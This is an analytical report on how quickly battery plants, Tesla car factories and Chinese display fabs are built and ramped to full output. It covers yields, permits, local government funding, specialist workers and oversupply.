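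Wrocław's yield was not unusual for the industry. LG took about two years to bring scrap down to roughly the level that Fraunhofer found typical after five years. Established Asian makers that copy their home factories almost exactly in Europe also have high scrap rates at first, according to Fraunhofer. LG's mistake was partly that it expected the Polish plant to reach 90% yield about a year sooner than it did.

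### The raid in Georgia

A new plant can depend heavily on visiting specialists, as a raid by American immigration officers showed in September 2025. They arrested about 475 people, 316 of them Korean, at a site near Savannah, Georgia, where LG and the Korean carmaker Hyundai were building a 30-gigawatt-hour battery plant. A Korean official described the Koreans as technicians and specialists who had come to set up machinery, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the workers were mainly employees of LG's suppliers (Claims Journal (2025)). Much of the knowledge needed to start the plant therefore belonged to firms other than LG and Hyundai.

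The Koreans flew home after about a week in detention. Muñoz expected a delay of at least two to three months because the company would have to replace them, according to Transport Topics' *Hyundai Says Battery Plant Delayed After Immigration Raid*. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Hyundai-LGES Georgia plant manages regulatory costs ahead of delayed opening* reports that many of the workers later returned on new visas.

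LG and Hyundai had planned to open the plant in late 2025. They opened it in April 2026, according to Electrek (2026), probably four to six months late. Muñoz said the company had caught up and was opening on time, which is hard to reconcile with the original plan. He also said the building had been mostly complete by December and that more than 500 people worked there. Staff were still calibrating the production processes shortly before the opening, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Hyundai battery plant in Georgia set to open months after ICE raid* (2026). In July, The Korea Herald's *SK On-Hyundai battery joint venture begins US production* described the LG-Hyundai plant as still under construction, so the date of its first saleable cells is uncertain.

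The raid comes close to an experiment, because it suddenly removed the specialists and left the building, machines and money in place. The effect of losing them is hard to isolate, because the officers also arrested more than 150 other workers, and the American tax credit for buyers of electric cars ended the same month, which gave LG and Hyundai less reason to hurry. But the detained Koreans were installing machines and training the local staff, and nobody at the site could easily take over either job.

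LG's plant in Wrocław had lost access to many of the company's specialists in 2020 without such a clear setback. LG normally set up and tested production lines in Korea before shipping them to Poland, but during the pandemic Korean experts could not easily travel there to install them. Those already in Poland stayed longer, others helped remotely, and the plant's yield still rose that year. Remote help may have worked because some experienced people were still at the plant, whereas the Georgia site lost hundreds at once.

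The IEA reports that even experienced manufacturers increase production more slowly in regions with young battery industries. It attributes this to shortages of specialised workers and of equipment makers who can solve problems quickly. A technician may be able to reach a broken coating machine the same day if the machine's maker has staff nearby, but for a plant in Georgia he might need a flight from Korea and the right visa.

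### Working plants without enough orders

The IEA also finds that most battery plants can need more than five years from the start of operations to get close to nominal output. Korean makers say their newest plants reached 90% yield in one to three months, but yield measures only the share of cells that are good. A plant may make very few bad cells on its first line and still need to install most of its other lines and find customers. The Ohio plant's first year shows that a plant can approach nominal output much faster when its process works and its owner wants every cell.

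From 2024 onwards, weak demand was a larger problem than yield at several Korean companies' plants. LG's Wrocław plant ran at about half its capacity in 2024 because carmakers were buying fewer batteries, according to Bloomberg's *EV Battery Maker Calls for Cheaper EU Energy to Counter China*. A year earlier, LG had planned to expand the plant from 70 to 100 gigawatt-hours by 2025. The low output in 2024 is poor evidence that LG still had trouble making good cells there.

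The same thing happened in the United States. SK On laid off 958 people in Commerce, Georgia, in March 2026, more than a third of its workforce there. In April it moved production from its first plant to the second and began converting some lines to make storage batteries. Its new 35-gigawatt-hour joint plant with Hyundai, also in Georgia, started production in June, about a year late. Kothari reported in *Hyundai's $5 Billion EV Battery Plant In Georgia Powers Up* that weak sales of electric cars made it unclear when the plant would reach full capacity.

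The IEA considers LG, SK On and Samsung SDI, the third large Korean battery maker, especially exposed because they built much of their American capacity with carmakers that have since cut their plans for electric cars. Without American tax credits, LG would have made an operating loss of about 650 million dollars in 2024, when it was paying for factories that it could not fill. Its losses in 2019 had come partly from scrap from Wrocław.

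Some of these plants may now have to repeat part of their ramp. Ultium spent $70 million converting part of a car-battery line in Tennessee to make LFP cells for energy storage, according to AutoTechInsight's *Ultium Cells starts mass-producing LFP cells at Tennessee plant for ESS sector*. The building, dry rooms and trained staff are already there, but engineers have to find new coating and drying settings for the different electrode material.

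## How did Tesla build faster in Shanghai than in Nevada or Berlin?

Tesla broke ground on a car factory in Shanghai in January 2019 and assembled its first trial cars there that October. Its plants in Nevada and near Berlin took much longer to start production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) treat Shanghai as one of the better guides to how quickly a company could build a robot factory, because assembling cars is mechanically similar to assembling humanoid robots.

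The three plants began with different work. Shanghai and Berlin assemble cars. Presses stamp sheet metal and robots weld it into bodies, which then go through painting and final assembly. Nevada makes batteries. Panasonic, the Japanese electronics company, supplies the cells there, and Tesla packs them into modules. Four modules in an aluminium case form the battery pack of a Model 3, a mid-sized saloon launched in 2017.

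| Plant | First products | Construction started | Production started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Battery packs, then cells | About two years before the first batteries | Packs by mid-2016, cells in January 2017 |
| Shanghai car plant | Cars | January 2019 | Trial cars in October 2019, saleable cars by December |
| Berlin | Cars | By May 2020 | 2022, after the final permit in March |
| Shanghai storage plant | Large batteries for power grids | May 2024 | February 2025 |

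The two-year figure for Nevada comes from Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China in Less Than a Year* (2020), which says the Nevada plant took twice as long to produce its first batteries as the Shanghai plant took to start production. This comparison exaggerates how much Tesla had improved, because the Nevada plant makes batteries and the Shanghai plant makes cars.

### Nevada: too many robots at once

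Panasonic began mass-producing cells in Nevada in January 2017, and Tesla expected the plant to make 35 gigawatt-hours a year by 2018, according to Fortune (2017). The first serious trouble came at the next step, assembling the cells into modules. Tesla delivered only 222 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017 and told shareholders that the automated module line was the main constraint (Tesla, 2017).

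That line had four zones, and outside suppliers had done key parts of the first two. Those zones didn't work as promised, so Tesla had to redesign them. On the *TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, management said the company was trying to do in six to nine months what would normally take about 18.

Tesla's quickest remedy was to automate less. It added several semi-automatic lines, made up of small automated stations, and kept improving the original ones. By early May 2018 this had largely removed the bottleneck, and Tesla (2018) admitted that it had added "too much automation too quickly". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Airlifts Robots To Save Money* (2018) reported that Tesla was still waiting for a fully automated line designed by Grohmann, its German automation subsidiary, which it expected to match three or four of the old ones, and that it flew six planeloads of equipment from Germany that month.

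Tesla had a similar problem at its car factory in Fremont, California. The main assembly line depended on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, and the lifters were often out of order. Their probabilities of working multiply, as step yields do. If a line needed 100 lifters at once, and each worked 99% of the time independently of the others, all 100 would work only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Tesla built a second, simpler line, modelled on the one for its older cars, and reached its target of 5,000 Model 3s a week at the end of June 2018.

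Tesla took much longer to sustain that rate. The production figures in its *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) imply an average of about 4,100 cars a week in the quarter after the announcement. The quarterly average didn't pass 5,000 until the spring of 2019.

By then the constraint had moved again, this time to batteries. At the end of July 2018 the Nevada factory was making them at a rate of about 20 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Tesla (2018), well short of the 35 Tesla had forecast. The Drive (2018) reported that a Panasonic executive said his company's batteries had become the bottleneck, and that Panasonic was expanding from 10 production lines to 13.

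### Shanghai: a familiar car and a helpful city

Preparatory work on Tesla's Shanghai site began in December 2018, according to the construction news outlet The B1M (2019). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, attended the groundbreaking on 7 January 2019 (CleanTechnica, *Highlights From Elon Musk's Visit To Shanghai*, 2019). In late October, he said on the *TSLA Q3 2019 Earnings Call* (2019) that trial production had started that month and that the plant had built four cars.

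So the first trial cars came after about nine months, slightly more than the eight that Denain and Rivière give. Tesla counted ten months until the plant was "ready for production", and the city counted twelve until it officially opened in January 2020.

Tesla handed the first 15 cars to employees on 30 December 2019, as Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019) reported. Four days later Tesla (2020) announced that it had made just under 1,000 saleable cars at the plant and had shown that it could build more than 3,000 a week there. At that rate, 1,000 cars would take two or three days.

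The demonstrated rate also excluded battery packs. Tesla had only begun making packs in Shanghai in late December, so most of the early cars must have used packs from elsewhere, probably Nevada. Fortune (2020) identified local pack supply as the limit on output. During 2020 the plant passed 5,000 Model 3s a week, according to Tesla (2021). In 2025 the district government said the plant made one car every 30 seconds (Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*), or about 20,000 a week if the lines never stopped.

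Tesla already knew how to build the Model 3 when it brought the car to Shanghai. It had designed the Model 3 for easy assembly, with fewer than 50 steps on the final line, about 70% fewer than usual. Every Model 3 used the same body frame, whereas the older Model S had more than 80 versions. Tesla also simplified the factory. Fremont built the Model 3 on two final assembly lines, one of them added in a hurry, while the Shanghai plan in Tesla's *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) has only one. In Shanghai, stamping, welding, painting and assembly share a single space.

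Tesla said that its Shanghai factory cost about 65% less to build, per car of annual capacity, than its Model 3 production system in the United States. The American figure probably includes the cost of lines that Tesla had to rebuild or work around, which exaggerates Shanghai's advantage. Cheaper construction in China must also account for part of the saving.

The city helped in ways unrelated to the design. It set up a task force, and officials aimed to cut the approval period from the usual 15 months to five, according to Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2019). Several Chinese banks were to lend most of the construction money. In October the state-owned grid company connected the plant to its first power line, 168 working days after the permits. Ivan Su, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, called this "quite fast, even by Chinese standards" in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set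 Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019). The speed of the government's approvals surprised him most.

Nearby suppliers took on some of the harder work. Saint-Gobain, a French glass maker, built a factory in Shanghai for the car's windows, and LG Chem made the cells in China, in the same 2170 format that Panasonic used in Nevada (Pandaily's *Tesla Shanghai Factory Ready for Production*). Buying cells from LG kept yield problems like those LG was having in Poland out of Tesla's own factory.

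The first phase was also smaller than Tesla had planned. In mid-2018, Tesla expected an initial capacity of 250,000 cars and battery packs a year. When trial production began, the plant had machines for 150,000 cars a year, and local production of battery packs was still two months away.

### Berlin: permits, water and a change of plan

Tesla began work near Berlin about as promptly as it had in Shanghai. It announced the Chinese plant in July 2018 and broke ground six months later. It chose the German site in November 2019, according to Fortune (2022), and was laying foundations by the following May. Berlin fell behind after that, taking at least 28 months from the announcement to its first saleable cars, compared with about 17 in Shanghai.

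Tesla caused part of the permit delay at its Berlin factory by changing its plans. The factory was due to open in July 2021, but in June Tesla amended its permit application to add a cell plant with a capacity of 100 gigawatt-hours a year. Fortune (2021) reported that Brandenburg's state government considered the change large enough to require a new public consultation, which would last until mid-August. Officials could assess the revised plans only after that. Tesla could keep building in the meantime, but it could not make cars for sale without the final permit.

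In a separate dispute, two environmental groups had sued the state's environment office over a 30-year permit to pump more groundwater for the factory. They argued that officials had ignored the effect of climate change on the supply. A ruling in their favour could have stopped the plant altogether, according to Fortune (2022), but the state issued Tesla's final permit on 4 March 2022, the day set for the first hearing. The lawsuit may have made officials more careful, but its effect on the opening date is hard to establish.

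The approval came to more than 23,700 pages, with about 400 conditions that Tesla still had to meet before it could start production (BNN Bloomberg (2022)). The conditions included equipment to monitor emissions and measures to protect the groundwater.

Construction was also slower in Berlin. Clean Energy Wire (2022) attributed the missed opening date to building delays and missing approvals. In October 2021 Tesla invited 9,000 local people to tour the factory. If the plant was ready to make cars by then, which the tour doesn't prove, it took 17 months from the foundations, compared with less than 12 in Shanghai, and the wait for the permit added about five more. On that rough assumption, permits account for about half of the gap between the two plants after construction began.

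### Cells are harder than cars

Tesla's attempt to make its own battery cells went much more slowly. In September 2020 it presented the 4680, a cylindrical cell 46 millimetres wide and 80 millimetres tall, and said it would cut the cost of making batteries by 56% within three years. Tesla expected part of the saving to come from coating the electrodes with dry material instead of the usual wet slurry, which has to be dried in ovens.

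In January 2021 Tesla expected Berlin and its new plant in Austin, Texas, to start building cars with these cells that year. But in October 2022 Asia Business Daily's *Tesla also takes a step back on battery internalization* reported that the company had postponed cell production in Berlin indefinitely and was moving most of the equipment to Austin. Tesla's plans for the Berlin cell plant had reopened the permit process for the car factory in June 2021.

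Industry sources put the yield on Tesla's trial line in Fremont at 40 to 50%. At 45%, a line uses twice as much material per good cell as at 90%. The figure is an outside estimate for a trial line, so it is weak evidence of what a full-scale plant could achieve. Tesla had been building factories for years by then and had plenty of engineers at its oldest car plant nearby, but it had no working dry-coating line to copy, and experience with car factories could not provide one.

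Panasonic is in a better position at its newer plant in Kansas, where it is repeating a cell line it has proven in Nevada. Its engineers can start with working settings and several years of improvements. In 2018 Jerome Guillen, a senior Tesla executive, said that changes to the Nevada cell lines would raise each line's yield and speed. Some changes would fit the existing lines, but new lines and later factories would benefit most, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla President Jerome Guillen Lays Out Path Forward For Gigafactory 1* (2018).

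A proven process spares Panasonic the kind of trouble Tesla had with the 4680 cell, but a cell plant still takes longer to build than a car-assembly plant in Shanghai. Ultium's second American plant also repeated a process that worked, and it took about two and a half years from the start of construction to first deliveries. New operators in Kansas also have to learn the work, as they did at LG's plant in Poland.

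### Is the factory itself a product?

Tesla calls its factories "the machine that builds the machine". It argues that engineers should treat a factory like a car, designing it as a whole, finding its faults in use and building a better version next time. The idea predates the trouble in Nevada. In 2016 JB Straubel, then Tesla's chief technical officer, called that plant a "chance to reinvent battery manufacturing" (Fortune (2016)).

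The best evidence for the claim comes from Fremont, because the location stayed the same there. In 2019 Tesla was installing a line for the Model Y SUV and said that lessons from the Shanghai design were helping it move faster than planned. It forecast that the new line would cost about half as much per car of capacity as its American Model 3 system. Production began in January 2020, ahead of schedule. However, Tesla could use an existing site, and the saving was a forecast that compared the new line with an expensive first attempt.

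Shanghai's early output also fits the claim. The plant demonstrated 3,000 cars a week less than three months after trial production began, while Tesla's American plants had needed about nine months to get the Model 3 past 2,000 a week. The city government's help doesn't explain this difference, because it couldn't make the welding robots work. But an exact copy of a line that already worked would also have started quickly, so the fast start doesn't prove that the new factory had a better design.

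The opening dates suggest that location explains Shanghai's speed better than factory design does. Berlin came after Shanghai and should have been the better design, yet it took nearly twice as long to build and open. Tesla's own forecast also counts against the design explanation. In August 2018, when it had already fixed the worst of its American problems, Tesla expected the first Shanghai cars in about three years, but they came in a little over one.

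The company may have been cautious, and it was planning a larger first phase. Still, the fast approvals and bank loans came after that forecast. Tesla also had a strong reason to hurry, because China had just raised its tariff on American cars to 40%. Location, including the priority local officials gave the project, therefore seems to explain most of the early opening. Tesla's experience in the United States probably did more to reduce the cost and speed up the first months of production.

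Tesla's second Shanghai plant also suggests that location helped Tesla build faster. It assembles Megapacks, grid storage batteries that Tesla was already making in the United States. The plant started operating nine months after groundbreaking in May 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). It cost 1.45 billion yuan (about $200 million), while total investment in the car factory, including later phases, was 50 billion yuan.

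Tesla's car plant and its much simpler storage plant in Shanghai both took about nine months to make a first product, so complexity was not what determined how long they took. Denain and Rivière estimate that new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months and sometimes as little as six, so Tesla's two plants were only somewhat faster than usual.

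## How quickly are large display fabs built and filled?

Chinese makers of flat-panel displays take about two years to get a first product from a large fab (a factory that makes displays or chips), compared with about nine months at Tesla's Shanghai plants. After their first product, two of the largest display fabs reached their design capacity in a little over a year, while most battery plants can take more than five years to get close to theirs.

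### From a sheet of glass to a screen

A liquid-crystal display (LCD) is a grid of tiny shutters in front of a lamp. Each red, green or blue dot has a liquid-crystal shutter and a transistor. The transistor sets the voltage across the liquid crystal, which controls how much light gets through.

LCD makers begin with the transistor array. Machines coat a sheet of glass with thin films of metal, insulator and silicon, etching each film into a pattern before adding the next. A second sheet carries the colour filter, a pattern of red, green and blue patches. In cell assembly, machines put liquid crystal between the two sheets, seal them together and cut them into panels. Module assembly then adds polarising films, driver chips and the backlight. The array is probably the hardest part to copy, because the process is a coarser version of chipmaking.

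The machines process whole sheets, so a larger sheet produces more screen area each time. A fab's generation, or Gen, refers to the size of its sheets.

| | Gen 8.5 | Gen 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sheet | 2,200 × 2,500 mm | 2,940 × 3,370 mm |
| Area | 5.5 m² | 9.9 m² |
| 65-inch panels per sheet | 3 | 8 |
| 75-inch panels per sheet | 2 | 6 |

The number of panels per sheet rises faster than the sheet's area because large panels fit the larger sheet better. A 65-inch panel measures about 1.44 by 0.81 metres, so three fit on a Gen 8.5 sheet and cover 64% of it, while eight fit on a Gen 10.5 sheet and cover 94%. Hendy's *Gen-10 Fabs Will Create Upheaval in the Display Market* gives a rule of thumb that profit rises in proportion to the sheet's area, but the cost of the fab rises only with the square root of that area. By that rule, a Gen 10.5 fab would earn 80% more profit than a Gen 8.5 fab for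 34% more capital.

Larger sheets don't in themselves lower the yield, because a speck of dirt ruins one panel and leaves the others on the sheet intact. Larger panels, however, need a lower defect density for the same yield. Under the simple formula yield = exp(−AD), where A is the panel's area and D is the density of damaging defects, a 90% yield of 65-inch panels allows about 0.09 defects per square metre, or less than one on an entire Gen 10.5 sheet. Larger sheets are also harder to handle, and breaking one destroys eight panels at once.

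### Seven fabs and their dates

The Japanese electronics company Sharp began operating a Gen 10 fab at Sakai in July 2009, and the fab's glass sheets were still the largest in the industry six years later, according to TrendForce (2015). Then BOE, the largest Chinese LCD maker, began the first Gen 10.5 fab, in Hefei in eastern China. TCL CSOT, the display subsidiary of the electronics group TCL, followed with two fabs in Shenzhen, t6 and t7. Sharp and its owner Foxconn were also considering a fab of this size.

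The last three fabs in the table make OLED displays, in which each dot emits its own light and needs no lamp.

| Fab | Construction began | First panel or start of production | Mass production | Design capacity (sheets a month) | Full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOE Hefei, Gen 10.5 | December 2015 | December 2017 | Early 2018 (expected) | 120,000 | First quarter of 2019 |
| TCL t6, Shenzhen, Gen 10.5 | November 2016 | November 2018 | March 2019 (planned) | 90,000 | End of 2019 |
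| BOE Wuhan, Gen 10.5 | Late 2017 (planned) | September 2019 | December 2019 | 120,000 | Far below it in 2020 |
| TCL t7, Shenzhen, Gen 10.5 | By November 2018 | End of 2020 (planned) | By March 2021 (first phase) | 90,000 | Still ramping in 2021 |
| BOE Chongqing, Gen 6 OLED | December 2018 | – | November 2021 (planned, first phase) | 48,000 | After December 2022 (planned) |
| BOE Chengdu, Gen 8.6 OLED | March 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 | 32,000 | After June 2026 |
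| TCL t8, Guangzhou, Gen 8.6 OLED | October 2025 | – | Second half of 2027 (planned) | 22,500 | – |

BOE broke ground in Hefei on 2 December 2015 and planned to start production in the second quarter of 2018, according to *BOE unveils Hefei plant for massive LCD panels* (Chu, 2015). It had a working panel after just over 24 months. The fab reached full load in the first quarter of 2019, according to BOE's share issue plan, *2021 年非公开发行 A 股股票预案（修订稿）* (2021). TCL's t6 fab started production after 24 months and reached its designed output at the end of 2019, according to TCL Technology's *Annual Report 2019 (Summary)* (2020). Both fabs therefore took a little over three years to go from groundbreaking to full load.

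BOE states design capacity as the number of glass sheets it starts each month, so a fab at full load may still be scrapping many of its panels. Design capacity is not a hard limit either. In 2020 TCL raised t6 from 90,000 sheets a month to 98,000, according to TCL Technology's *Annual Report 2020 (Summary)* (2021).

### What a production ceremony marks

BOE (2017) announced that it had put the Hefei fab into production on 20 December 2017, ahead of schedule. The Korean newspaper ETNews described the event as a lighting ceremony, where a company shows its first working panels, and said BOE gave out samples of 75-inch screens. In *BOE Makes Big Bet on Big Screens* (2017), Caixin Global expected products to reach the market early in 2018. The fab took more than another year to reach full load.

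BOE's Chengdu fab had two such starts within six months. On 30 December 2025 the company said it had begun early production there, but Hsiao, in *BOE 8.6G AMOLED production line in Chengdu to begin production early*, explained that the fab was only moving from construction to preparing for mass production. BOE held a mass-production ceremony on 17 June 2026, where it displayed the names of more than ten customers. Mertens (2026), in *BOE officially starts mass producing IT AMOLED displays*, doubted that all of them had ordered the laptop panels the fab was making. The fab had not yet reached full capacity, according to China Daily's *China's production line to bring thinner, cheaper laptop, tablet displays* (2026).

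A display fab can run far below capacity in its first year of mass production. BOE dates mass production at Wuhan to the end of December 2019, but the fab's 2020 revenue was only 1.78 billion yuan. At full load and perfect yield, it would have made about 11.5 million 65-inch panels that year. Spread over that many panels, the revenue comes to about 150 yuan ($22) each, and panels of that size sell for many times as much. Accounting rules may have kept some trial output out of the revenue figure, but the fab must have run far below its design capacity. EqualOcean's *Shortly Hit by the Pandemic, BOE to Seek Growth in 5G Era* reports that production in Wuhan dropped during the city's quarantine, which partly explains the shortfall.

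### Are fabs still getting faster to build?

BOE planned to take 34 months over its Chengdu fab, according to DSCC's *BOE Formally Announces B16 G8.7 IT OLED Fab*, and declared mass production in less than 27. The 34 months may include time to install machines for later phases, which BOE didn't need in order to make that declaration, so the real gain may be smaller. Chinese display makers also often start production earlier than planned, so their schedules probably include spare time. The Hefei fab started early, and so did t9, an LCD fab in Guangzhou that TCL had expected to open in 2023, according to TCL Technology's *Annual Report 2022 (Summary)* (2023).

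Older fabs are a better comparison for Chengdu than the plan. Hefei was due to have screens on the market about 27 months after groundbreaking, and TCL expected mass production at t6 after 28. By this measure, Chengdu was hardly faster than these fabs, which were begun eight years earlier, though its first panel came about three months sooner than theirs. Chengdu should have been quicker to build than Hefei because it processes only about a sixth as much glass, but OLED panels are harder to make than LCDs and have their own yield problems.

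TCL finished the main structure of its t8 fab in 151 days, which it called an industry record, counting from 30 November 2025 (TCL CSOT, 2026). But TCL had announced that it "officially broke ground" on 21 October (TCL CSOT, 2025), and counting from then, the structure took 191 days. That is still much faster than at t6, where TCL took a year to get the roof on (TCL, 2020). Visionox, another Chinese display maker, took about six months to build the structure of its Gen 8.6 OLED fab in Hefei, starting in February 2025 and topping out by August, according to TechNode's *World's first FMM-free 8.6-gen AMOLED line completes main construction* (2025).

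The quicker shell may not bring the first panels much sooner. TCL expects construction of t8 to take 24 months in total (Zheng, 2025, *TCL China Star Breaks Ground on World's First Large-Scale 8.6-Gen Printed OLED*). t6 started production within the same time, despite its slower shell. The remaining work at t8 includes power systems, clean rooms and machines for printing OLED material onto the glass. TCL has used that process in volume only since late 2024, on smaller sheets in Wuhan, so it may have allowed extra time for problems.

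### How BOE and TCL saved time

BOE and TCL each began a second Gen 10.5 fab about two years after the first. BOE's Wuhan fab had the same sheet size and capacity as its Hefei fab, and TCL's t7 likewise matched t6. Engineers could reuse much of the layout and the list of machines, and people who had just started one fab could move on to the next. If BOE began work in Wuhan in late 2017, as Display Daily's *BOE Formalises Second G10.5 Plan* forecast, it made its first panel there after 21 to 23 months, slightly less time than it took in Hefei.

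Neither company waited for its first Gen 10.5 fab to run at full load before starting a second. PowerCo took a similar risk when it began a second battery plant before the first had made any cells, but BOE knew its process much better. In Hefei alone, it already had two LCD fabs that used smaller glass sheets.

Building several fabs in a row didn't always make each one faster. BOE opened Gen 6 OLED fabs in Chengdu in 2017 and Mianyang in 2019, each with a capacity of 48,000 sheets a month, and planned to open a third fab, also with that capacity, in Chongqing in late 2021. It allowed 35 months for the first phase in Chongqing. Tianma, a smaller Chinese maker, had lit a panel at its own Gen 6 OLED fab in Wuhan only 15 months after it began investing, according to UBI Research's *Tianma Unveiled the China's First Panel Produced in a Gen6 LTPS AMOLED*. The gap is partly because a first panel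 comes well before production. BOE also seems to have spread out its spending on purpose, since it planned to add capacity in Chongqing in three steps of 16,000 sheets a month, according to TheElec's *Company hopes to double panel shipment in 2021*.

Ordering machines early also saved time. BOE had ordered several thin-film deposition machines from Applied Materials by November 2016, less than a year after breaking ground in Hefei (Applied Materials, 2016). Such machines can take a year or more to arrive. For BOE's newer fab in Chengdu, DSCC expected the first orders in March 2024, the month construction began, and delivery by mid-2025.

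Building contractors had plenty of practice by then, because Chinese display makers kept ordering similar halls. That practice may explain why the shells at t8 and Visionox were built so quickly. But both fabs have much less capacity than t6, so it's hard to say how much of the gain in speed came from experience.

#### Money from local governments

TCL CSOT's chief executive told Zheng that a large display fab normally takes five to seven years to pay for itself. A company that financed each fab from the profits of the last would have to wait about that long before starting another. BOE and TCL could start another after two years largely because local governments shared the cost.

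The regional government was to invest $3 billion of the first $3.9 billion for BOE's Wuhan fab, according to Display Daily. The provincial government took 47% of the Chengdu fab, and an industrial development fund in Shenzhen invested in t7 alongside TCL. BOE kept control of the Wuhan fab, as the city's state investor agreed in December 2018 to vote as BOE wished. In January 2021 BOE agreed to buy 24% of the fab from that investor and a provincial fund for 6.5 billion yuan. The fab had by then been in mass production for a year, so the public investors had carried much of the risk during construction.

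The city of Fuzhou lent BOE 10.9 billion yuan without interest and later cancelled 6.3 billion of the debt. Cities offer such terms because a fab attracts other employers. Chengdu has more than 100 display companies, with combined revenue of 109 billion yuan in 2025, according to China Daily.

#### Glass from next door

A Gen 10.5 sheet is about three metres wide and less than a millimetre thick, so moving it any distance is slow and risky. Hendy reports that the industry widely agrees the glass plant has to stand beside the fab. Corning, the American glass maker, built one next to BOE in Hefei. Corning shipped its first samples in late 2017, as BOE was preparing to light its first panel, and opened the plant in May 2018 (Corning (2018)).

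Corning's glass plant in Wuhan was late. It made its first prototype only in January 2021, a year after BOE had declared mass production at its LCD fab there, according to Lee (2021) in *BOE's Wuhan LCD factory paired with Corning's Gen 10.5 glass factory*. BOE must have brought its first glass sheets from elsewhere, perhaps Hefei. A fab can evidently start without a glass plant next door, but filling it without one may be harder. Lee expected the new plant to raise BOE's output of large panels.

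### Glut and closures

The funding that let companies start so many fabs also let them build too many. When BOE broke ground in Hefei in 2015, the analyst Li Yaqin thought a glut was unlikely because the world would have only two fabs for such large sheets three years later, but she told Chu it was hard to say what would happen if more companies built them. Within about two years, companies had plans for up to 735,000 Gen 10 sheets a month, according to figures from the research firm IHS that Hendy cites. He found that display makers usually build about half of what they announce, partly because they announce fabs to deter rivals. Even half of the planned capacity would have been three times that of BOE's Hefei fab.

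An oversupply of large panels also lowers the price of small ones, because a Gen 10.5 fab can make almost any size of screen. In 2019 panel prices fell to a historic low. TCL CSOT's revenue rose by 23% that year, but its profit fell by 58.5%. A Chinese broker's report, *面板行业* (2019), estimated that average prices for 32-inch and 55-inch panels had dropped below cash cost, which excludes the cost of the fab.

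BOE's Hefei fab and TCL's t6 both reached full load during this glut. Once a company has paid for a fab, running it can reduce losses if each panel sells for more than the materials, energy and labour that go into it. Battery makers have less reason to do this because materials make up so much of a cell's cost, and LG ran its Polish plant at about half capacity when orders fell. The quick ramps in Hefei and Shenzhen are therefore good evidence that the fabs worked, but not that the market needed them.

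Older fabs in other countries closed or were sold. Samsung and LG Display, the two large Korean makers, began to leave LCD production, and BOE cited the closure of foreign capacity as one reason prices recovered. TCL bought Samsung's LCD fab in Suzhou, near Shanghai, so its capacity remained. In 2021 TCL CSOT made a profit of 10.65 billion yuan, eleven times that of 2019, but large-panel prices were already falling sharply again in the second half of the year, according to TCL Technology's *Annual Report 2021 (Summary)* (2022).

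New display fabs lead to the closure of older ones, sometimes years later, so adding up the new fabs overstates how fast the industry's total capacity grows. Hendy found that when Gen 8 fabs spread from 2007 onwards, owners of older fabs took between two and ten years to begin withdrawing them.

The same thing could now happen with OLED. BOE's fab in Chengdu, Visionox's in Hefei and TCL's t8 have a combined design capacity of 86,500 sheets a month, and all three are meant to supply screens for laptops and tablets. Samsung Display already makes OLED panels on sheets of this size.

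## Why have Chinese flexible OLED lines had lower yields than Samsung's?

BOE's LCD fab in Hefei reached full capacity a little over a year after making its first panel. BOE had much more trouble with flexible OLED screens, which most expensive phones now have. Its first flexible OLED fab, B7 in Chengdu, started production in October 2017. Three years later, Apple was already buying iPhone panels from Samsung Display but still judged BOE's to be far below the standard it required.

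### From plastic film to a finished screen

Manufacturers build flexible OLEDs on plastic film so that they can bend. Loose film would crumple in the machines, so manufacturers first spread liquid plastic over a sheet of glass and bake it solid. This carrier glass stays under the film for most of the process, and *Samsung vs. BOE*, a comparison of the two companies' supply chains by the think tank MacroPolo, calls it indispensable. A bubble or speck of dust in the film can break the fine wiring on top of it.

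The transistors in an LCD only have to set a voltage, but an OLED pixel glows in proportion to the current through it, so its transistors have to carry a steady current and match their neighbours closely. The ordinary silicon film in a television LCD conducts too poorly for this, so OLED makers melt the silicon with a laser for a tiny fraction of a second, and it crystallises as it cools. Engineers call the result low-temperature polysilicon (LTPS) because the layers underneath stay cool enough to survive. If the laser's energy varies between pulses, the finished screen can show stripes.

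The most expensive phones have LTPO screens, which combine polysilicon transistors with metal-oxide ones. Oxide transistors leak less current, so the screen can refresh a still picture less often, which saves battery power. But LTPO needs extra layers, each of which can have a fault, and hydrogen that improves the polysilicon can damage the nearby oxide.

To make the coloured layers, a machine heats organic materials in a vacuum until they evaporate. The vapour settles on the sheet through a fine metal mask, a very thin foil with holes where the dots should be. Red, green and blue each need their own mask. If a mask sags, warms up or sits a few thousandths of a millimetre out of place, colours land on the wrong dots. Dirt in a hole can leave the same dead dot on sheet after sheet until someone cleans the mask.

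Water and oxygen destroy the organic layers, so machines seal them under thin films. A pinhole in the seal can let in enough moisture to cause a dark spot that keeps growing after the panel has passed its first inspection. The sealing material must also be very dry; BOE's contained less than 0.01% water, according to MacroPolo. Finally, in a step called laser lift-off, a laser shines through the carrier glass from behind and frees the plastic. Dust on the glass can block the beam, making the film stick and tear, which ruins a panel that has already been through nearly every machine in the fab.

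Insiders told The Elec in 2020 that yield at B11, BOE's second flexible OLED fab, in Mianyang, was especially low in the stage where machines put the light-emitting layers, the seal and a touch film on top of the transistors. They said module assembly had a higher yield at B11 than at the older B7.

### Yields from 10% to 90%

TCL CSOT, Visionox and Tianma also make OLED phone screens, but most public yield estimates concern BOE. Those estimates depend heavily on what counts as a good panel. PhoneArena's *Samsung may still be first with a bendable phone* reported that BOE's yield was 70% overall but only single digits when counting just the panels good enough for Apple.

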